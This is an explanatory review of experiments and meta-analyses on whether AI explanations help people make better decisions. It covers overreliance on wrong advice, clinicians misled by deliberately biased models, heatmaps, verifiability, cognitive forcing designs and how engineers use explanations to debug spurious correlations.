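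Four years earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had covered only nine articles and found no detectable effect of explanations over predictions alone. Evidence from three times as many articles now suggests a small effect, though it may not hold up in better experiments.

Haag's figures cover only accuracy. An explanation might also save time, help a doctor justify a decision to a patient, or teach people something they use in later cases. Haag excluded experiments in which the explanation arrived after the decision, so the analysis could not detect much of this learning. In some of the experiments, the people without explanations also saw how confident the AI was, which makes them a stronger comparison group than people who saw only its answer.

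### Better than people alone, worse than the AI

People with AI advice can outperform people without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore looked for human–AI synergy, where people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. They pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people without it by a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.64, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27.

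The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

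In this analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy or to the gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, because it compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these may differ in many other ways. It also averages over conditions that could matter, such as whether people received feedback on their decisions. Other researchers have since reanalysed the same studies taking feedback into account.

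Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT and its successors. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so more capable AI has not produced synergy on average.

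The newer analysis suggests the opposite about explanations, though. Experiments in which the AI provided an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Explanations may have become more useful, because a language model's explanation can contain facts and arguments that the user didn't have, whereas a heatmap can only highlight parts of an image the user has already seen. But the analysis tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for their number, and experiments with explanations may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory and say that it does not establish a cause. To test whether explanations cause the gains, researchers would need to give people the same language model's advice with and without its explanations, as the experiments in Haag's analysis did for older systems.

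### Why people agree more when the AI is wrong

Studies more often find that explanations persuade people to follow AI advice, whether or not it is right, than that explanations have little effect because people ignore them.

In a hypothetical example, a person chooses between two options in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Explanations raise the share of right advice the person accepts from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50% to 70%. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

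| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the AI is right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
| Right decisions when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 6 |
| **Total right decisions** | **74** | **78** |
| AI alone | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, the person makes four more right decisions overall but accepts 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice, has increased along with accuracy, but a researcher who looked only at the totals would miss this and count the explanations a success. The person would still have made more right decisions by accepting every recommendation.

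This AI gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice, so to beat it, the person would have to overrule wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice. Without explanations, they overrule 50% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, a ratio of 2.5. With explanations, they overrule 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. Their judgement about when to overrule is slightly better with explanations, but not good enough to beat the AI.

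The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in two cases out of three, the same changes in acceptance would leave the total unchanged. If it were right only half the time, they would reduce the total from 65 to 60. An organisation that tests explanations with an accurate system may therefore see a benefit that disappears or reverses on cases the system handles badly.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, documented this pattern early on, using language software that is now long out of date. They had noticed that nearly all the experiments reporting benefits from explanations used an AI much more accurate than the participants. In one, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate, almost anything that makes people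 follow its advice more often will look helpful.

They therefore chose cases on which the AI and the people were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In total, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the words that most influenced the AI's answer scored 88%. The small difference could easily be due to chance, and the other two tasks showed no significant benefit from explanations either.

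That flat average hid two changes on the beer reviews and the law questions. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the software highlights the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either.

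Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could already get those reviews right by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

An experiment that never includes wrong advice can miss the harm explanations do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports gains from explanations, but its participants saw only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. In the illustration above, an experiment like that would have recorded only the rise from 80% to 90%.

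### Trust, responsibility and harmful switches

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested an AI whose accuracy they had lowered from 98% to 50% by tampering with some of its inputs. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether each of twelve cars was priced above or below $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with SHAP scores for the car's features.

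A switch was harmful if a person abandoned a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one (a "negative consultation"), and helpful if the person abandoned a wrong answer because the AI gave a right one. Over the twelve cars, people made an average of 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so consulting the AI did more harm than good.

After the task, people answered questions about how well they had understood the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. In the statistical model Matschak and colleagues fitted to the answers, people who found the AI more transparent tended to think it more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches (a combined effect of +0.428). After accounting for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches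 (−0.255), presumably because some people used what they understood to spot mistakes. Overall, perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches (a net effect of +0.173).

The experiment gives only weak evidence that explanations caused overreliance. They could plausibly do so by making people feel less responsible for checking, which would explain overreliance in people who understood the explanation. But explanations were assigned at random, and their correlation with harmful switches was just 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars. In a sample of 200, that could be chance. The stronger links are between questionnaire answers and behaviour, but people filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it as competent partly to justify having done so.

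### Professionals with a biased model

People recruited online have little at stake when they guess the price of a car. Professionals know their subject and are accountable for their mistakes, so they might be better at recognising a bad explanation. Researchers have tested people in several professions, including soldiers. Two sets of experiments in medicine and industry seem at first to contradict each other.

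Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the more discouraging results in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

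Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built systematically biased models to test whether explanations would protect clinicians from the bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, compared with using no AI, the biased predictions reduced accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine points with them.

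The explanations revealed the bias to anyone who could interpret them. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to why a patient can't breathe. A developer who saw this would probably have suspected that the model was using age as a shortcut, but the clinicians mostly didn't recover from the bad advice. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians can easily see that a patch of bone is highlighted, but they need some knowledge of how such models fail before they can conclude that the prediction should be disregarded.

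Regulators had suggested explanations as a safeguard against this kind of error. If explanations can't protect clinicians from a biased model even when they show the bias, they are unlikely to do so when the bias is harder to see.

### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. In the first experiment, 48 employees at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, inspected images of 200 circuit boards for defects. Everyone saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where on the board the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays,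 with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items people catch and the share of good items they pass. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. The AI alone scored 95.6% and 82.2% on the same measure, so both groups outperformed it only with heatmaps. Neither group took longer to decide with heatmaps.

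The published percentages also make it possible to work out roughly how many images people judged correctly, and where the improvement came from.

| | Factory workers (200 boards) | Radiologists (50 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, right | 195 | 45 |
| People with score only, right | 187 | 35.5 |
| People with score and heatmap, right | 197 | 39.5 |
| Right advice overruled, without and with heatmap | 6.5%, 1.4% | 27.6%, 17.9% |
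| Wrong advice overruled, without and with heatmap | 86.4%, 96.9% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

In both experiments, most of the gain came from people accepting correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. On average, each factory worker avoided about ten errors by rejecting less of the AI's correct advice, but only about half an error by overruling more of its mistakes, because the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The radiologists overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had heatmaps. This result is based on five X-rays, so it may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that heatmaps protect better against errors.

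Whether the radiologists did better than the AI also depends on the measure. They caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, with or without heatmaps, while the AI caught 71.4%. But they raised many more false alarms than the AI. The heatmaps' only benefit was to reduce these false alarms from about 14 to about 10 among the 43 healthy X-rays. Even with heatmaps, the radiologists' overall accuracy was well below the AI's. A hospital might still prefer the radiologists, since a missed lesion can be cancer and a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

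Telling participants how accurate the AI was might have produced some of this improvement without heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues did not tell them, so the people without heatmaps had to decide how much to trust a number from a system they knew nothing about, and they often overruled it when it was right. The factory workers might have overruled the AI less if they had known that it judged 97.5% of boards correctly, but the experiments had no group that could test this.

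Other evidence from medicine is closer to Haag's small average. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations had both good and bad effects.

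### What differed

Jabbour's and Senoner's results conflict less than they appear to. Like Senoner's participants, Jabbour's clinicians did a little better with explanations when the model was an ordinary one. The large losses came from predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased, whereas Senoner and colleagues used systems that were right at least nine times in ten. An explanation that mainly encourages people to agree with the AI will seem helpful when the system is usually right, but useless or harmful when its predictions are biased. In both medical experiments, explanations gave people little or no protection from wrong advice.

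The tasks also differed. A worker can see that a component is missing by looking at where it should be, so a heatmap that highlights that spot nearly gives the answer. To find the cause of respiratory failure, a doctor has to combine the X-ray with the patient's history and symptoms, because a bright area on the lung may fit both pneumonia and heart failure. Expertise probably mattered too, since the factory workers knew these products well, while most of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were hospital generalists, not specialists in reading X-rays.

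Of the three professional groups, only the factory workers overruled clearly more of the AI's mistakes when they had explanations. They could compare any spot the heatmap marked with the photograph of a faultless board, and the whole decision took them only about five seconds.

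## When does an explanation help someone catch a wrong answer?

The factory workers could check a heatmap in seconds, which is probably why heatmaps helped them catch mistakes. Most people who take advice from an AI would need much longer to check it, and sometimes checking isn't worth the time.

Suppose an AI's answers are wrong 10% of the time, and acting on a wrong one costs 20, in minutes, money or anything else. Accepting an answer unchecked then costs 2 on average. A check that costs 3 is not worth making, even if it would catch every error, but a check that costs 1 is. In general, a person gains by checking when

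$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check. Few checks catch every error. If a check catches only a share *d* of them, the left side becomes *p* × *d* × *L*. The check that costs 1 is then worth making if it catches 60% of errors, which saves 1.2 on average, but not if it catches 40%, which saves 0.8.

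An explanation can lower *c* by pointing to what needs checking. It can also help people see which answers are likely to be wrong, so they can focus their effort on those. But an explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing lowers *d*, because people may read it carefully and still miss the error.

### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, though not always consciously, so overreliance is partly a choice. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the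 AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

On small mazes (10 squares by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted route did not detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes (50 by 50), people shown the route accepted wrong exits less often and were more accurate overall. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it reduces the effort of checking an answer, because a person can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can trace a line through it, but solving a large one takes far longer than tracing. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change what they do.

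They then gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on). The list contained the same information as the highlighted line, but it worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following it on the maze was so tedious. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the formula predicts when *L* goes up.

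Mazes are an unusually good case for explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path running through a wall, and the participants had practised on mazes where they learned at once whether they and the AI were right. In the drone example, a heatmap over a farm truck's cargo bed contains no such visible mistake.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Many problems have solutions that can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check, such as a route through a maze. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction does not let a reader verify it, because the reader can agree that the factors matter and still not know whether the prediction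 is right.

If people can check every answer perfectly, even a very bad AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and solves the rest unaided, which gives

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

The gain is small, but it comes from an AI too inaccurate to rely on. If the AI were right 60% of the time, the same calculation would give 92%. The calculation leaves out the effort of checking and assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to which cases the person finds hard.

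To support the claim, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people with explanations did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanations did allow verification, and people and AI together beat either alone every time. The tasks in those five were mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two multiple-choice tests with interactive explanations.

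That is a perfect record, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. It would be more convincing if someone had sorted the explanations without knowing how the experiments turned out. The argument does explain why the same type of explanation succeeds in one task and fails in another, which a list of explanation types can't do. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify an AI's answer that Einstein was born in Ulm. But if the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the classification.

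Even a good check may expose a faulty argument without identifying the right answer. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its argument fails, but the person still has to solve the maze to find the correct exit. Fok and Weld also consider a harder question, which of three exits is nearest. They expect that showing the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would. The reader could then compare lengths, but would have to trust that no shorter routes existed.

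In many important decisions, a person has nothing like a route to check. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income and debts, but can't tell from the file whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes reveal an obvious fault, such as a cancer detector that responds to a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because an AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects answers with bad reasons will reject some correct ones.

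### Passages from the source or an explanation of it

People who use language models to extract facts from documents are in a better position, because they can check the answers against the document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of helping them do this. They recruited 162 people online and gave them facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

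The table applies their averages to 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. The counts are estimates from each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 22 | 6 |
| Three passages | 33 | 24 | 11 |
| Written explanation | 25 | 12 | 1 |

Written explanations nearly halved the time people took, but also the number of errors they caught. The drop in errors caught doesn't show up clearly in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with passages and 81% with explanations. These differences were not statistically significant. People given explanations also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts than the other groups did.

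The passages were a good compromise, but they made people reject more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain the whole answer. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species, people judged more accurately with the full article than with explanations.

This was a harsh test of written explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to mistake the model's defence of an answer for an independent review. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Still, a chatbot asked to explain its own answer is in much the same position as the model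 in this experiment.

People seem to want the evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly rated these documents the most useful information they had. They used the documents less when they also saw a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

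People may skip the evidence when an explanation is wrong but seems good enough. The evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, in which people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

### More accurate, but no better at spotting errors

Some explanations improve decisions without letting people verify the AI's answer. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment became more accurate with heatmaps, mainly because they overruled the AI less often when it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with written explanations. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each price, based on photographs and specifications, and was right 75%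 of the time. Some participants also saw its explanation, or its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

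Explanations raised people's accuracy by about three percentage points on average, entirely because they accepted more correct advice. People also overruled wrong advice slightly less often, though that change could easily be due to chance. The explanations supported the AI's verdict with photographs and specifications that people could already see, so they did not make the verdict easier to check.

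When the two separate verdicts agreed, people followed the AI more, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved as if they had not seen them. It was reasonable to take agreement as a good sign, since it may well be one outside the experiment, but people should then have taken disagreement as a warning.

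These results count against a loose version of Fok and Weld's argument, that explanations are useless if people can't verify them. Such explanations are useful when the AI is usually right and people are too reluctant to follow it. The results are still consistent with the stricter claim that these explanations don't help people do better than the AI alone, because every group scored below the AI's 75%. The small average benefit that Haag found could therefore exist even if explanations hardly ever helped people find an error.

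### Telling people where the system fails

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) is a more serious counterexample. In two experiments, people supervised a changing process with an AI's support, and some of them learned beforehand about one specific weakness of the AI. They performed better than those who used the same AI without the warning, particularly when the AI made a mistake. A warning like this shows people which answers to check but doesn't verify any of them.

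The cost formula shows why this can be valuable. Suppose the AI is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but its errors are concentrated in unusual cases. Out of every 100 cases, 80 are ordinary and the AI gets 2.5% of them wrong, while 20 are unusual and it gets 40% of them wrong. A wrong answer still costs 20, and a check that catches every error costs 3.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Losses prevented | Net result |
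|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check all 100 cases | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| Check the 20 unusual cases | 60 | 160 | +100 |

Someone who knows only the average error rate should not check any cases. If they also know where most of the errors are, they should check a fifth of the cases and will catch eight out of ten errors, although each check takes as much effort as before.

Fok and Weld distinguish knowledge about the system and the situation from an explanation of a particular answer. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The distinction is fair, but an organisation deciding what to tell its users may find that one sentence about snow helps them more than an explanation with every photograph.

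The warning did not reduce people's trust in the AI once they had used it, which should reassure developers who worry that admitting a weakness will drive users away. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found that when people predicted incomes with an AI's help, information about the AI's performance improved their results, and explanations of its strengths and weaknesses helped them match their trust to its reliability. But people can only be warned about a weakness that someone has already identified. Rieger and colleagues knew the weakness because they had designed the experiment, while a hospital that buys a diagnostic system may learn of one only after it has caused an error.

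### Learning from the outcome

Users might discover a weakness themselves if they found out which answers were wrong, but in most experiments they never do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any group of participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

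Berger and colleagues compared human–AI synergy across the results using Hedges' *g*, a version of the standardised mean difference. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

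This pattern makes sense if people have to learn what an explanation means. If the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had learned the correct diagnosis after each patient, they might have noticed that predictions tended to be wrong when bone was highlighted. An explanation would then act a little like Rieger's warning, except that users would have figured it out themselves.

The evidence for this is still thin. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have used tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that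 vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that people learned to follow an AI that performed better than they did, provided the task gave them useful signals. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that people learned to spot the AI's mistakes.

Feedback is also much easier to provide in an experiment than at work. A factory can test a circuit board and tell the inspector the result the same day, but a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Berger and colleagues point out that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, so experience may be least likely to make explanations more useful in some of the decisions where people most want them.

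### Showing the explanation later, or only on request

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. A cognitive forcing function interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

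*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such designs with the usual one, in which advice and explanation appear immediately. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for them. In the third, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

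When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. The designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. They did not improve overall accuracy, which was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

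Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on which mistakes matter most. It is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting right advice, as may be the case with a drug dose. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the extra effort brings no benefit. People also found the forcing designs more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses a design by asking its users may well choose the wrong one.

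The three designs require very different amounts of effort. The button takes one click, while a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases. Answering first means doing the whole task unaided, which loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Performance did not differ significantly between the designs in the experiment, which is a reason to try the button first, although the groups were too small to show that the three are equally good.

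The button in that experiment hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation, so people had to start thinking for themselves. Hiding only the explanation may do much less. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed 263 civilians the choices of a simulated decision-maker in medical emergencies, with the explanation displayed, hidden behind a button or left out. Trust was about the same whether the explanation was displayed or hidden. The scenarios had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not show whether either version helped people catch mistakes.

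Forcing does not always work, even against overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The designs failed most clearly among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, too, forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. Forcing may therefore mostly help people who are already inclined to be careful, even when it is meant to protect careless users.

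Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 474 people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text, and concluded that partial explanations can be valuable where overreliance is dangerous. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions, while better than no explanation, reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete solutions did. When people can easily check a complete solution, we would expect this result from the argument about checking effort, because removing part of the solution makes it harder to check.

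More elaborate explanations can also take up time without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation changed how often people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People took longest to decide after the most persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. They distinguished right from wrong predictions most clearly when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

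*To Trust or to Think* suggests using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In the example with 20 unusual cases, a 30-second wait on only those cases would take 10 minutes in total, instead of 50 for a wait on every case. But the software would have to recognise the unusual cases, and its users would need 30 seconds to spare, which an operator in combat may not have.

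## What do explanations give the engineers who build and repair a system?

An engineer repairing a system usually has more time and technical training than most users. She can spend a week on one fault and compare thousands of cases. Most importantly, she can change the system. If she finds that it bases predictions on a bad reason, she can prevent the later mistakes this would have caused, whereas a radiologist who notices the same problem can only overrule the prediction for one case.

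Wood concludes that explainability mainly benefits the people who design AI systems and those who troubleshoot systems that have started behaving in new and unwanted ways. Martens and colleagues likewise expect developers to use explanations to debug systems, choose features and improve training data.

Engineers can also find faults without explanations. They can sort a model's errors by hospital or type of customer, edit an input and run the model again, or train a second model without a suspicious feature. An explanation is worth an engineer's time only if it helps them find faults that these methods miss, or find the same faults sooner.

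### One repair from start to finish

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and that a hospital is about to start using. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag printed on some of the X-rays. Here is how a repair might go, with invented numbers.

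A doctor testing the model reports that it found arthritis in a healthy knee. The engineer draws a heatmap for that X-ray, which is bright over both the joint and a tag in the corner. She learns that the tag comes from a specialist clinic that supplied some of the training images. Nearly all of the clinic's patients have arthritis, so the model could have learned to treat the tag as a sign of the disease.

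At this stage she only has a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues also drew heatmaps for models they had confirmed did not rely on a tag, and the heatmaps often highlighted the tag anyway. If the engineer retrained the model because of the heatmap, she might spend days removing a cue the model had never relied on.

To find out, she can add the tag to X-rays that don't have it. Adebayo and colleagues define a score for this test:

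$$\text{cue score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added}}{\text{images without the cue that the model had put in another class}}$$

The engineer takes 200 untagged X-rays that the model called healthy, pastes the tag onto each and runs the model again. If 176 switch to arthritis, the score is 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as dependent on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1. If only eight X-rays switch, the score is 0.04, and she has to look for another cause. She should also paste on a blank rectangle of the same size, because the model might react to any strange object in the corner.

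She then crops the tags out of the training images, retrains the model and repeats the test. She also measures accuracy on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy X-rays that switch when she adds the tag (of 200) | 176 | 7 |
| Accuracy at hospitals that supplied training images | 94% | 90% |
| Accuracy at other hospitals | 75% | 87% |

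Accuracy falls at the familiar hospitals because the tag did predict arthritis there. An engineer who looked only at that figure would undo the repair. The figure for other hospitals also matters because the retrained model may have found a new shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, a cue that cropping out a tag would not remove.

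The heatmap led the engineer to look at the tag, but all her evidence that the tag caused the mistakes, and that the repair worked, came from the tests. She might also have found the tag without a heatmap by sorting the model's false alarms by hospital, which would have shown that many came from the specialist clinic. That takes a few minutes if the records name the hospital. A heatmap is more useful when the cue is something nobody recorded, such as a ruler lying beside the knee.

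### What engineers did with explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of them discussed how their organisations already used explanations. The most common users were machine-learning engineers, who used them to check whether a model's most important features made sense before deployment. The most popular kind of explanation was feature attribution, usually in the form of Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

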